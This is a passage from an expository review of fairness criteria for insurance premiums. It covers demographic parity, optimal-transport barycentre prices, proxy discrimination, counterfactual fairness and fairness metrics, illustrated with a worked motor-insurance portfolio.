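If the insurer may use the group, it can keep the order within each group. The best method comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, derived the most accurate price that satisfies demographic parity, here called the barycentre price. For each driver, the insurer

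1. ranks the driver by best-estimate price within their own group;
2. finds the best-estimate price at the same rank in the other group;
3. averages the two prices, weighting them by the groups' shares of the portfolio.

As a formula,

price(x,d) = Σ_d′ P(d′) · Q_d′(F_d(μ(x,d)))

F_d turns a best-estimate price into a rank in group d, and Q_d′ turns a rank into a price in group d′. Two drivers at the same rank in different groups get the same price, so both groups have the same price distribution.

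The cost follows from the averaging. Suppose the best-estimate prices at some rank differ by Δ. The common price is P(b)·Δ away from group a's price and P(a)·Δ away from group b's, which gives an average squared error of P(a)·P(b)·Δ². Averaging over all ranks gives the minimum cost of demographic parity:

P(a) · P(b) · W₂², where W₂² = ∫₀¹ [Q_a(u) − Q_b(u)]² du

W₂ is the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' best-estimate price distributions. In other words, the lowest possible error of a parity price equals the unfairness of the best-estimate price, measured by this distance. (*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) extends the approach to causal criteria.)

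In the worked portfolio, the two groups' best-estimate prices differ by €50 in the lowest fifth of ranks, by €150 in the middle three-fifths and by €50 in the highest fifth. So W₂² = 0.4 × 50² + 0.6 × 150² = 14,500, and the minimum increase in mean squared error is a quarter of that, 3,625. The €110 gap in averages accounts for 110²/4 = 3,025 of this increase, and the remaining 600 comes from matching the shapes of the distributions as well as their averages.

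| Requirement | What the insurer may use | Cheapest price | Excess squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mileage | Unawareness | 400 |
| Equal averages | Mileage and group | Residualised | 3,025 |
| Full parity | Mileage, group and a lottery | Barycentre | 3,625 |
| Equal averages or full parity | Mileage and phone network | €125, €175 or €225 | 3,825 |
| Equal averages or full parity | Mileage | Flat | 4,625 |

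The insurer needs the lottery because many drivers have the same best-estimate price. In group a, all 400 low-mileage drivers tie for the lowest four-fifths of ranks. To match the two groups' price distributions, the insurer must pick 100 of them at random to pay €125 and charge the other 300 €175. In group b, it charges 300 of the 400 high-mileage drivers €175 and the other 100 €225. Without a lottery, the most accurate parity price in this portfolio is again flat.

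Chzhen and colleagues assume in their theorem that prices have no ties, and in practice they break ties by adding a small random number to each prediction. That number may be only a hundred-thousandth of a unit, but here it would decide whether a driver pays €125 or €175. Random tie-breaking matters little when a model uses many detailed rating factors, because ties are then rare, but a GLM built on broad categories will produce many ties.

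Even without ties, people with identical rating factors can pay different barycentre prices, because a driver's rank depends on who else is in their group. High mileage puts a driver in the top fifth of group a but is ordinary in group b. The 100 high-mileage drivers in group a therefore all pay €225, while most high-mileage drivers in group b pay €175, even though their expected claims are €50 higher.

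Lindholm and colleagues found a different oddity in their example of age, sex and pregnancy costs. A 30-year-old woman and a 50-year-old woman both have expected costs of 50, the younger because of possible pregnancy and the older because of her age. A method that uses only best-estimate prices therefore gives both the same reduction. This is hard to justify for the older woman if the reduction's purpose is to share the cost of pregnancy.

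The same example shows that demographic parity can reduce accuracy less than ignoring the attribute does. The average squared error, including the part due to luck, was 100.00 for the best-estimate price, 197.20 for the unawareness price and 152.97 for a price with full demographic parity, even though the common distribution used for parity was not the optimal one. Women cost up to 30 more than men of the same age, and a price that ignores sex does not reflect that difference. But the women are younger, so their average cost is only about 12 higher, and a price that uses sex needs only modest changes to give both sexes the same price distribution. If a regulator bans the use of the attribute, achieving parity may therefore reduce accuracy much more than it needs to.

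### When similar treatment leads to similar averages

The barycentre price gives up equal treatment of people with the same rating factors. Dwork and colleagues showed that if an insurer starts from equal treatment instead, whether the groups' average prices are nearly equal depends on how far apart the groups are under the chosen similarity measure.

Take the similarity condition from the opening section, |price(x) − price(x′)| ≤ L · d(x,x′). Pair each member of group a with a member of group b (for groups of unequal size, split people into fractions). Within a pair, the prices differ by at most L times the distance between the two people, so the group averages differ by at most L times the average distance. The tightest bound comes from the best possible pairing:

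|E[price | D = a] − E[price | D = b]| ≤ L · d_EM

Here d_EM is the earthmover distance, the smallest average distance that any pairing achieves. Dwork and colleagues proved the result for the probabilities of outcomes. They also showed that, if no two people are more than 1 apart, some rule that meets the similarity condition reaches the bound. Treating similar people similarly therefore cannot guarantee a group difference smaller than the bound.

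In the worked portfolio, let the distance be 0 between drivers with the same mileage and 1 between drivers with different mileage, and let L be €100, the amount that high mileage adds to claims. However the insurer pairs drivers from the two groups, at least 60% of pairs have different mileage, so the bound is €60. The discrimination-free price reaches this bound. If both groups had the same mix of mileage, the bound would be zero and the groups' average prices would have to be equal.

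In a lending example from Dwork and colleagues, everyone in a minority has a low credit score, while most of the majority have high scores. A lender wants to show better loan offers to high scorers. Parity requires it to treat the minority like the majority as a whole, and the similarity condition requires it to treat the majority's low scorers like the minority. Meeting both requirements leaves little except the same treatment for everyone. When groups are this far apart, Dwork and colleagues suggest keeping parity and relaxing the similarity condition between members of different groups, which they regard as the essence of preferential treatment. The barycentre price is comparable in that it preserves the order within each group but not equal treatment across groups.

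### Avoiding proxies does not produce parity, nor the reverse

A regulator might hope that a single rule would deal with both proxies and group differences. Lindholm and colleagues tested this in *What is Fair?*, starting from a formal definition of proxy discrimination. They treat a price as a function of the customer's rating factors x and the portfolio's distribution P. The price avoids proxy discrimination if

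price(x,P) = price(x,Q)

for every pair of portfolios P and Q that have the same mix of rating factors, the same mix of groups and the same claims distribution for each combination of x and d. The portfolios may differ only in how strongly the rating factors and the attribute go together.

A second version of the worked portfolio also has 500 drivers in each group, 500 at each mileage and the same four expected claims, but mileage is spread evenly across the groups. The unawareness prices change from €110 and €240 to €125 and €225, so they fail the definition's test. The discrimination-free prices are €125 and €225 in both versions.

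A flat price equal to average claims can fail this definition, a consequence that Lindholm and colleagues do not discuss. In their smoking example, total claims would fall slightly if smoking and sex were unrelated, and so would a flat price set to cover them. Yet nobody can infer anyone's sex from a price that everybody pays. The definition is therefore sensitive to changes in a portfolio's total cost as well as to inference about individuals.

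A price can avoid proxy discrimination and still violate demographic parity. In the pregnancy example, men are on average 10 years older than women. If we keep those ages but set expected claims equal to age for both sexes, the best-estimate, unawareness and discrimination-free prices all equal age. Sex plays no part in these prices, yet men still pay 10 more on average. Lindholm and colleagues let men's claims vary more than women's, which makes the same price fail two other group criteria: equal average price given actual claims, and sufficiency. The sufficiency failure is technical, because men and women who pay the same price have the same average claims and only the spread differs.

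For the reverse case, Lindholm and colleagues construct a factor whose real effect on claims cancels its effect as a proxy. Suppose, in round numbers, that half the drivers have taken a safety course, which lowers expected claims by €60. Group b's expected claims are €100 higher than group a's. Group b makes up 80% of the drivers who took the course and 20% of those who did not.

| | Group a | Group b | Unawareness price | Discrimination-free price |
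|---|---|---|---|---|
| No course | €200 | €300 | €220 | €250 |
| Course | €140 | €240 | €220 | €190 |

An insurer that ignores the group sees no benefit from the course, because the people who took it mostly belong to the group with higher claims. Everyone pays €220, so the price satisfies demographic parity, but only because the model has used the course as a proxy for the group. The discrimination-free price restores the €60 discount and breaks parity: group a now pays €238 on average and group b €202. A regulator who checked only the group averages would approve the price that gives drivers no credit for a course that makes them safer. (The price would not have to be flat in a larger portfolio, where factors unrelated to the group could still move it.)

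Lindholm and colleagues also give an example of a price that meets all three group criteria but uses the attribute directly. In that example, claims are unrelated to the attribute, but the attribute partly determines the rating factor, so the best-estimate price has to subtract the attribute's influence on the rating factor. The red-car example of Kusner and colleagues works similarly.

### From yes-or-no decisions to prices

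The best-known impossibility result in this field concerns probabilities, such as the chance that a borrower defaults. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a score can meet three fairness conditions only if it predicts perfectly or both groups have the same default rate. The first condition, *calibration within groups*, requires, for example, that among members of either group who receive a score of 20%, about 20% default. The other two, the *balance* conditions, require that defaulters have the same average score in both groups, and that people who repay do too. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the default rates are nearly equal.

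The core of the proof takes one line. Let k be a group's default rate, h the average score of defaulters and l the average score of those who repay. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its default rate, so

k = k·h + (1 − k)·l

Balance makes h and l the same for both groups. If the groups have different default rates, the equation must hold for two values of k, and that is possible only if h = 1 and l = 0, which is perfect prediction.

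The first step also applies to prices. If a price is calibrated within groups, each group's average price equals its average claims. In the worked portfolio, such a price averages €120 in group a and €230 in group b. A price therefore cannot be calibrated within groups and have equal group averages when the groups' average claims differ.

The full theorem doesn't hold for insurance claims, because they can take many values. Suppose some drivers will claim either €0 or €200 with equal probability and pay €100, while others will claim either €1,000 or €1,200 with equal probability and pay €1,100. Group a consists mostly of the first kind of driver and group b mostly of the second. The price is calibrated in both groups, and people with the same actual claims pay the same whatever their group, even though average claims differ between the groups and prediction is far from perfect. The example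 is contrived, since in motor insurance almost any driver may go a year without a claim, but it supports Lindholm and colleagues' warning that proofs about yes-or-no outcomes do not necessarily apply to insurance.

### Are the conflicts only apparent?

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two kinds of fairness do not conflict in principle. He says that both can express the same moral concerns, and that they appear to conflict because people apply them without stating why they think the groups differ.

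Binns's main example is college admissions. If an admissions panel concludes that disadvantage lowers one group's scores on a standardised test by 100 points on average, it can treat an applicant from that group with 1,500 points as similar to an applicant from the other group with 1,600. Under this adjusted measure of similarity, individual fairness requires much the same correction as group parity. If the panel instead attributes the difference to free choices, it has no reason to adjust the measure or to demand parity. Binns also denies that individual fairness treats people as individuals, because a model gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features.

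Formally, he is right that the choice of measure can remove the conflict. An insurer could define two drivers as similar if they hold the same rank within their own groups. Similar drivers would then get the same barycentre price, except where a lottery breaks ties. The theorem of Dwork and colleagues does not rule this out, because the distance between the groups is zero under that measure.

But the measure has to be defensible. In the worked portfolio, it would count a low-mileage driver in group a, with expected claims of €100, as similar to a high-mileage driver in group b, with expected claims of €250. This might be defensible if group b had been pushed into distant suburbs and had to drive far to work, but much less so if its members simply liked driving. Most real differences probably have mixed causes, and an adjustment based on the group average will be too large for some people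 and too small for others.

The loss of accuracy also remains. A college can count 1,500 points as 1,600 without paying for the difference, but an insurer that counts a €250 driver as a €100 driver must still pay the €250. Whatever similarity measure the insurer adopts, a price with full parity in this portfolio has an excess squared error of at least 3,625. Binns therefore offers an answer to the conflict between group and individual fairness, but not to the one between group fairness and accurate prices.

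### Is parity the right goal for premiums?

Baumann and Loi argued in 2023 that demographic parity is the wrong criterion for insurance premiums. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), Baumann places work on insurance within the broader view that the right measure of fairness depends on the ethics of the domain and the harms people may suffer there.

The case against parity is strongest under actuarial fairness, because equal average prices make the group with lower expected claims subsidise the other, by €55 per driver in the example portfolio. Lindholm and colleagues also reject parity as a general requirement for insurers, partly because the necessary adjustments depend on each company's mix of customers and so would be hard to explain or regulate.

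Someone who rejects parity for these reasons will probably prefer sufficiency, the requirement that people who pay the same price have the same expected claims whatever their group. In the worked portfolio, however, no price based on mileage alone meets this requirement, because group b's expected claims are €50 higher at either mileage. An insurer could meet it only by using the group, which anti-discrimination law often forbids. Once the insurer charges each group different amounts, sufficiency becomes too easy to satisfy. The residualised price satisfies it because no two drivers from different groups pay the same, even though everyone in group a is overcharged by €55. A useful test would also require prices to match expected claims within each group.

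Even when prices match claims, the claims themselves may reflect an injustice. Group b's extra €50 may arise because its members could find housing only in areas with dangerous roads. Lindholm and colleagues raise a similar concern about telematics, the recording of driving behaviour by a device in the car. Night driving may predict accidents so well that race adds nothing to the model, but past limits on where people could live and work may explain who drives at night. They therefore recommend that insurers monitor differences between groups and look for their causes, though they do not think insurers should have to eliminate the differences.

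## Why counterfactual fairness depends on the causal model

To work out what a customer would have paid as a member of another group, an insurer has to assume which of the customer's other characteristics would also have been different, and by how much. Two insurers with identical data but different assumptions can therefore disagree about whether the same price is counterfactually fair.

### Causal graphs and structural equations

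A causal graph is a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. The arrows never form a loop, so no variable can cause itself. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (Baer, Gilbert and Wells, 2019) describes three patterns that recur in work on fairness.

A *mediator* is a variable through which a cause produces its effect. If belonging to group b leads people to drive more, and driving more leads to claims, then mileage is a mediator. A *confounder* influences two variables and so makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. In an example from Côté and colleagues, credit history correlates with claims because income, which the insurer does not record, influences both. A *collider* is a common effect of two variables, and selecting people by it can create a correlation between its causes. If group and temperament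 both influence who buys from a particular insurer, the two may be correlated among its customers although they are unrelated in the population.

A structural equation says how a variable gets its value from its causes. For mileage in the worked portfolio, it could be

X = m_D + U

Here m_D is the average mileage of the driver's group, 0.2 for group a and 0.8 for group b, and U is everything else that affects how much this person drives. Mileage can now take any value, and 0 and 1 are the earlier low and high levels. In *Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Hardy (2023) draws an insurance graph in which every rating factor and the loss have a background variable like U.

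Kusner and colleagues compute a counterfactual in three steps:

1. Infer the background variables from what is on record. A driver in group a with mileage 0.5 has U = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.
2. Change the protected attribute, here from a to b.
3. Recompute everything that depends on it. The driver's mileage becomes 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1.

The equation works in one direction only. Changing the group changes mileage, but driving more does not move anyone into group b.

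### The red-car example with numbers

In the red-car example from the opening section, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while members of one racial group prefer red cars for unrelated reasons. Suppose half the drivers belong to that group (D = 1) and half do not (D = 0). Let U be aggression, with mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, and let X measure how red the car is:

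X = D + U

expected claims = 200 + 100U

An insurer that fits a linear model to colour alone gets

price = 200 + 80(X − 0.5)

The slope is 80 and not 100 because some of the variation in colour comes from the group and has nothing to do with claims. A driver of average temperament has expected claims of €200 in either group, but pays €160 if D = 0 and €240 if D = 1. If the insurer adds race to the model, it gets

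price = 200 + 100(X − D) = 200 + 100U

Switching the group now adds 1 to both X and D, and the two changes cancel. This price is also more accurate, with an excess squared error of zero, compared with 2,000 for the price based on colour alone.

Adding the protected attribute to an ordinary regression makes it counterfactually fair only if, in the causal graph, the attribute has no effect on claims by any route. Suppose group members' expected claims are also €50 higher at any level of aggression. The regression then gives 200 + 100(X − D) + 50D, so the same person would pay €50 more as a member of the group. Kusner and colleagues show that the regression also fails if X affects the outcome, as a neighbourhood does when the police make more arrests there.

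Otherwise the price should depend only on things the attribute does not influence. Kusner and colleagues offer three ways to find them, which they illustrate by trying to predict the first-year grades of 21,790 American law students without bias by race or sex. The simplest is to use recorded factors that the attribute does not affect, but they thought this dataset had none. The second is to assume a hidden trait, here knowledge, and infer it from test scores and earlier grades. The third is to predict each factor from race and sex and keep only the residual, which is how an insurer builds the residualised price.

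### Holding mileage fixed or letting it change

In the continuous portfolio, the residualised price is

price = 175 + 100(X − m_D)

The driver in group a with mileage 0.5 pays €205. If she had belonged to group b, with U still 0.3, her mileage would have been 1.1 and she would still have paid €205. But changing her group while keeping her mileage at 0.5 would lower her price by €60, to 175 + 100(0.5 − 0.8) = €145.

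The first comparison gives the *total effect* of the group on the price, and the second gives the *direct effect*. The discrimination-free price, 125 + 100X, has the opposite pattern. She pays €175, which stays the same if we switch her group but keep her mileage fixed, and rises to €235 if her mileage changes too.

| Price | Formula | Direct effect of a switch from a to b | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
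| Best-estimate | 100 + 100X, plus 50 in group b | +€50 | +€110 |
| Unawareness (linear fit) | 110 + 130X | 0 | +€78 |
| Discrimination-free | 125 + 100X | 0 | +€60 |
| Residualised | 175 + 100(X − m_D) | −€60 | 0 |
| Flat | 175 | 0 | 0 |

(The unawareness formula assumes that mileage varies as much within each group as it did in the original portfolio.)

Published definitions differ on which effect counts. Kusner and colleagues mean the total effect. They warn that comparing two people with the same X from different groups compares different people, since someone in group a with mileage 0.5 drives more than that group's average, while someone in group b with the same mileage drives less than group b's average. Dong and Quan (2026), in *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness*, cite the same definition but write down the direct effect, which requires the same prediction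 for two policyholders who differ only in the sensitive feature. Any price that ignores the attribute passes that test, including the unawareness price. Yet Dong and Quan object to simply leaving out a credit score, because credit limits and payment history can together reconstruct it.

A compromise is *path-specific fairness*, which lets the attribute affect the price by some routes but not others. Kusner and colleagues discuss a version of the Berkeley admissions case, in which women were rejected more often because they applied to more competitive courses. They argue that if women chose their courses freely, the effect of that choice on admission is acceptable and only a direct effect of sex would be unfair. By the same reasoning, the discrimination-free price is fair if members of group b drive more by choice, but perhaps not if they drive more because they had to live in distant suburbs.

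The causal model also determines whether the protected attribute has an effect through mileage. Suppose the attribute is a low credit score, as in the Québec study, and low income causes both low scores and long commutes. Changing someone's credit score would then not change their mileage, so the total effect would equal the direct effect. The discrimination-free price would be counterfactually fair even by the stricter definition, but the residualised price would not. Data on mileage, credit scores and claims could look the same if credit scores did affect mileage.

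### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

The total effects in the table equal the gaps between group averages in the original portfolio. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues that a similar result holds in general.

A counterfactually fair price satisfies demographic parity if background traits have the same distribution in every group. If everyone in group a were switched to group b, counterfactual fairness means that the distribution of their prices would stay the same. But people in group a have the same mix of background traits as people in group b, so after the switch their prices would be distributed like those of the real group b. The two groups' actual prices must therefore have the same distribution.

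They also prove the converse, that anyone can turn a price with demographic parity into a counterfactually fair one. They do this by defining the background trait U as the parity price itself. Since the price then depends only on U, switching the group cannot change it.

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared methods on the law-school data, split into four groups by race and sex. One simple benchmark standardises predictions within each group. Another takes each person's rank within their group and assigns the prediction at that rank in the whole population. Their root mean squared errors were 0.919 and 0.921, against 0.881 for a linear model with no fairness constraint and 0.936 for the hidden-knowledge method of Kusner and colleagues. Both benchmarks and the hidden-knowledge method passed a test for equal distributions of predictions across groups. The residual method was more accurate than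 these three, at 0.908, but clearly failed the test. So Rosenblatt and Witter's claim that simple benchmarks outperform the causal methods holds only if failing the test counts against the residual method.

Kusner and colleagues proved (Lemma 2) that a counterfactually fair price satisfies parity when the recorded data determine every background trait the price uses, and any recorded factors it uses are independent of the protected attribute given those traits. The residual method assumes errors that are independent of race and sex. If its predictions violate parity, this assumption is wrong for the law-school data, and nobody should treat the method as counterfactually fair there.

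Silva, who co-wrote the original definition, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024). He accepts that counterfactual fairness implies parity in the simplest causal model, but denies that parity implies counterfactual fairness. Applied to the portfolio, his counterexample gives every driver two background terms, U_a and U_b, for how much they would drive as a member of group a and of group b. Both terms are normally distributed with the same spread, and their correlation is ρ.

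If ρ = 1, the two terms are equal and the residualised price is counterfactually fair, as before. If ρ = 0.5, the driver with U_a = 0.3 pays €205, but in group b her U_b would average only 0.15 and her price would average €190, with a standard deviation of about €35. The residualised price satisfies demographic parity whatever ρ is. No data can reveal ρ, because nobody observes the same driver in both groups, even in an experiment that assigns people to groups at random.

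A correlation of 1 is not enough for the converse to hold. If U is distributed symmetrically around zero, an insurer could charge 175 + 100U in group a and 175 − 100U in group b. Both groups would have the same price distribution, but the driver who pays €205 in group a would pay €145 in group b. The converse also requires prices to rank drivers in the same order in both groups.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Rosenblatt and Witter start from a price alone and build whatever causal model makes it fair. Silva objects that calling a price U does not make it a cause of anything. His objection seems decisive for insurance, where the causal model should describe real customers. The first theorem is still useful to a regulator, because a price that violates parity cannot be counterfactually fair if the attribute is independent of the background traits and no route through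 the rating factors counts as acceptable. Parity alone does not prove that a price is counterfactually fair.

Demographic parity may even be the wrong group criterion to check. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) studied yes-or-no predictions where the attribute and the outcome are linked only by a defect in the data. If the defect is biased recording of outcomes, as when police bias affects which crimes are recorded, counterfactual fairness coincides with demographic parity. A bank, however, may have repayment data only for people who chose to borrow from it, and that choice may have depended on their finances and on the protected attribute. In that case, counterfactual fairness coincides with sufficiency, which Anthis and Veitch call calibration.

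### Five families of premium

Côté, Côté and Charpentier's *A fair price to pay* (2025) uses a causal graph designed for insurance to define direct and indirect discrimination, and sorts fair pricing methods into five families. Their later toolbox gives an example of each. Four are the best-estimate price, the unawareness price (which they call unaware), the discrimination-free price (aware) and the barycentre price (corrective). The fifth, the hyperaware premium, averages the corrective premium over everyone with the same rating factors, so the insurer can quote it without knowing the customer's group.

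In the worked portfolio the group can enter a price as a direct input, through inference from mileage, or through its real effect on mileage. The formulas treat these routes differently:

| Family | Group as a direct input | Inference of the group from mileage | Group's effect through mileage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate | Open | Not needed | Open |
| Unaware | Blocked | Open | Open |
| Aware | Blocked | Blocked | Open |
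| Hyperaware | Blocked | Used to reduce the gap | Partly offset |
| Corrective | Used to remove the gap | Not needed | Offset |

In the continuous portfolio, the corrective premium equals the residualised price because mileage has the same spread in both groups. The hyperaware premium, again fitted linearly, is 143 + 64X. Its total effect is €38, which is less than the discrimination-free price's €60 but well above zero.

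Côté and colleagues list the hyperaware premium as free of demographic disparities, but their Québec results do not support that. In a portfolio with average claims of about $190 a year, the distance between the price distributions of customers with low and high credit scores was $62.7 for the unaware premium, $49.9 for the aware and $49.8 for the hyperaware. Only the corrective premium, which uses the credit score to set the price, brought the distance close to zero, at $0.9.

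The aware premium can also be interpreted causally, as an estimate of what claims would be if everyone had mileage x, because averaging over the group with fixed weights is the standard way to correct for a confounder. This interpretation holds only if the group is the sole common cause of mileage and claims. Côté and colleagues assume no unobserved confounders, which is a strong assumption when the attribute is a credit score. If income affects both car choice and claims, and the score measures income imperfectly, the premium for a car model will still include some of the effect of income.

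### What causal criteria cost in accuracy

In the original red-car example, the counterfactually fair price was also the most accurate one. This is not true in the worked portfolio, because expected claims at any given U differ between the groups. They are 120 + 100U in group a and 230 + 100U in group b. A counterfactually fair price can depend only on U, so the most accurate one is halfway between the two. This is the residualised price, which has an excess squared error of 3,025.

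*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) divides such a loss among the causal paths that produce it. In the portfolio, removing the group's direct effect while leaving the €60 effect through mileage adds 625 to the loss, and then removing the mileage effect adds another 2,400. In the reverse order, removing the mileage effect adds 900 and removing the direct effect adds 2,125, so the division depends on which effect the insurer removes first. On several real datasets in the paper, causal fairness and predictive performance were almost always in tension. The law-school experiments of Kusner and colleagues fit this pattern, with the error rising from 0.873 for the full model to 0.918 with residuals and 0.929 with hidden knowledge.

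In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) study yes-or-no decisions, such as admissions at a college that wants both more graduates and a more diverse student body. They prove that policies constrained by causal fairness are almost always worse for both goals than some unconstrained policy. Under one prominent definition of causal fairness, the college must admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their test scores.

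The same thing can happen to prices under Silva's correlation ρ. Suppose the price rises by s_a for each unit of U_a in group a and by s_b for each unit of U_b in group b. For drivers in group a to expect the same price after a switch, s_a must equal ρ·s_b. For drivers in group b, s_b must equal ρ·s_a. Together these give s_a = ρ²·s_a, so unless ρ is 1 or −1, both slopes are zero and the price cannot vary with U_a or U_b. The cost of strict counterfactual fairness therefore jumps from 3,025 to 4,625 as soon as ρ falls below 1, although the insurer could not detect that change from any data. In practice, an insurer would have to accept approximate fairness. Kusner and colleagues mention a method that enforces it under several competing causal models at once.

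Anthis and Veitch are more optimistic because they measure accuracy in a target population free of the defects in the training data. They prove that the best counterfactually fair predictor is also the most accurate one in that population if the link between attribute and outcome comes only from how people entered the dataset. If that selection depended on the outcome, the overall frequency of outcomes must also be the same in both populations. They give no comparable guarantee for biased recording. The result could apply to an insurer whose customers are an unrepresentative sample of the drivers it wants to price, but not to one whose group b really does cost more, since that group's higher claims will continue next year.

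Silva discusses this difficulty in lending. A business owner may face a higher risk of default because local customers are prejudiced, and a counterfactually fair score doesn't remove that risk. He suggests that lenders could still screen out extreme cases with an ordinary prediction, and that governments or charities could share the cost of the loans that fail.

### Can anyone's sex or race be switched?

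Some statisticians object that a counterfactual about race makes no sense. Nilforoshan and colleagues quote their slogan, "no causation without manipulation". On this view, the effect of race has no clear meaning because nobody can change a person's race and watch what happens. Anthis and Veitch illustrate the problem with Bob, a Black defendant whom a court has rated as high-risk. If Bob were white, his parents might be white too, or the change might go back further. He might have grown up in the same majority-Black neighbourhood or somewhere else. Anthis and Veitch say that the literature has no established answer about which version to use, and they do not offer one.

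One reply is to replace race with something people can manipulate, such as the name on a job application, which changes the race an employer perceives. For insurance, the equivalent is to request two quotes that differ only in the stated sex. This measures the direct effect of stated sex on the price but leaves out any effect sex has through mileage or occupation.

Kusner and colleagues defend the broader counterfactual by treating a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. Silva adds that the complexity of race does not rule out that some meaningful aspect of it can be a cause. These replies persuasively counter the claim that race has no effects, but they leave open which changes an insurer should imagine.

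Whether a price is counterfactually fair can depend on that choice. Suppose that being born into group b would have raised a driver's mileage by 0.6, but that joining the group last year, with her home and job already settled, would have raised it by only 0.2. The first switch leaves the residualised price unchanged, and the second lowers it by €40. The discrimination-free price rises by €60 under the first switch and by €20 under the second. A regulator that required counterfactual fairness would have to specify which switch it meant before an insurer could compute a compliant price.

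## How each kind of fairness is measured

Real prices rarely meet a fairness criterion exactly, so researchers measure how far they fall short. The choice of measure can determine whether a price is judged fair. UNSW BusinessThink reports that Fei Huang and Giles Hooker found that standard statistical tests can mask discrimination in insurance prices.

### One number for each kind of fairness

Boonen and colleagues give each kind of fairness a single score, with sex as the protected attribute. Their group score is the ratio of average prices:

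group score = E[price | women] / E[price | men]

A ratio of 1 means the two groups pay the same on average. In the worked portfolio, with group a in place of women and group b in place of men, the ratio is 136/214 = 0.64 for the unawareness price and 145/205 = 0.71 for the discrimination-free price. The residualised price has a ratio of 1, since both groups pay €175 on average, but 80% of group a pay €155 or less, compared with 20% of group b. The ratio also depends on costs unrelated to risk. If the insurer adds €100 to every policy for expenses, the ratio for the unawareness price rises from 0.64 to 0.75, although the gap between the groups is still €78.

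For individual fairness, Boonen and colleagues find each customer's nearest neighbour, the person whose rating factors are most similar, and compute

individual score = 95th percentile of |price(x) − price(x′)| / d(x, x′)

where x′ is the neighbour. Lower is better. The distance d is the Gower distance, which averages the differences between two people over all rating factors. A numerical factor contributes the difference divided by the factor's range in the data, and a category contributes 0 if the two people match and 1 if they don't.

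Suppose an insurer uses four factors, including age, which ranges over 80 years. Two drivers who differ only by one year of age are (1/80)/4 = 1/320 apart, so a €5 price difference gives a ratio of 1,600. If the insurer adds a fifth factor on which the two drivers agree, the ratio rises to 2,000 even though the prices haven't changed. Quoting prices in cents multiplies the ratio by 100. These ratios are therefore comparable only between prices for the same portfolio, with the same factors and currency unit.

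The score also doesn't measure whether a price difference is justified. An extra year of age may really lower a young driver's expected claims by €5, but a flat price that doesn't reflect this still gets a perfect zero. When Boonen and colleagues searched for compromise prices, they found what appears to be a flat price, with near-perfect fairness scores and very poor accuracy. The formula also breaks down in the plainest case of unequal treatment, when a man and a woman match on every rating factor but are charged different prices, because the distance between them is zero.

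The counterfactual score uses a causal forest, a collection of decision trees designed to estimate how an effect varies between people. The trees sort customers with similar rating factors into leaves, and in each leaf L the insurer computes

difference in L = average price of women in L − average price of men in L

The score is the median of these differences, and zero is best. If women pay €50 more than men in half the leaves and €50 less in the other half, the median is zero. It is also zero if two leaves of 50 customers each show no difference while women pay €60 more in a third leaf of 900, because each leaf counts equally, whatever its size. Boonen and colleagues acknowledge that the median can mislead and also plot the full distribution of differences.

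A more basic limitation is that the forest compares people with similar rating factors, so its score is closer to a measure of the direct effect of sex than of the total effect. If the forest splits the worked portfolio by mileage, the unawareness price gets a perfect score, although its total effect is €78. The residualised price, which had no total effect in the continuous version of the portfolio, fails by €60. If the forest makes no split, everyone is in one leaf and the score is the gap between the group averages. A price that ignores sex can therefore get a non-zero score because the men and women in a leaf still differ in their rating factors.

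### Two scores for accuracy

Boonen and colleagues measure accuracy by the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between price and actual claims. As the opening section explained, most of that gap is luck. Suppose luck gives each driver's claims a standard deviation of €2,000. The scores for the worked portfolio are then as follows, with differences taken as group a minus group b:

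| Price | Ratio of averages | Forest score, split by mileage | Forest score, one leaf | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate | 0.52 | −€50 | −€110 | €2,000.0 |
| Unawareness | 0.64 | 0 | −€78 | €2,000.1 |
| Discrimination-free | 0.71 | 0 | −€60 | €2,000.2 |
| Residualised | 1 | +€60 | 0 | €2,000.8 |
| Flat | 1 | 0 | 0 | €2,001.2 |

The flat price differs from a driver's expected claims by €65 on average, yet its RMSE is only 0.06% above the minimum. A small difference in RMSE is therefore weak evidence that customers would fare similarly under two different prices.

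Their other accuracy score, the normalised Gini index, measures how well prices rank customers by risk. Rank n customers from the lowest price to the highest, and average the ranks with each customer weighted by actual claims. Then

normalised Gini = (average rank by price − (n+1)/2) / (average rank by claims − (n+1)/2)

where the denominator repeats the calculation with customers ranked by their actual claims. Suppose one driver in four has a claim and pays the second-highest price. The average rank by price is 3, a perfect ranking would give 4, and the index is (3 − 2.5)/(4 − 2.5) = 1/3. Because only the order counts, an insurer could double every price without changing the index. The unawareness and discrimination-free prices in the worked portfolio also get the same index, since both charge high-mileage drivers more. The index therefore gives no sign of the €30 proxy effect between them.

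### Shares of the variation in prices

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, use two separate measures for group differences and for proxy discrimination. Both are shares of the variance of prices, so they lie between 0 and 1, and neither changes if the insurer adds a fixed amount to every price. The measure of *demographic unfairness*, which they take from earlier work, is

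UF = Var(E[price | D]) / Var(price)

One measure is the share of price variation that lies between the groups' averages. It compares only averages, as the ratio of averages does, so it can be zero even when the groups' price distributions differ. For full demographic parity, Lindholm and colleagues instead suggest finding the largest vertical gap between each group's cumulative price distribution and that of the whole portfolio, then averaging these gaps over the groups.

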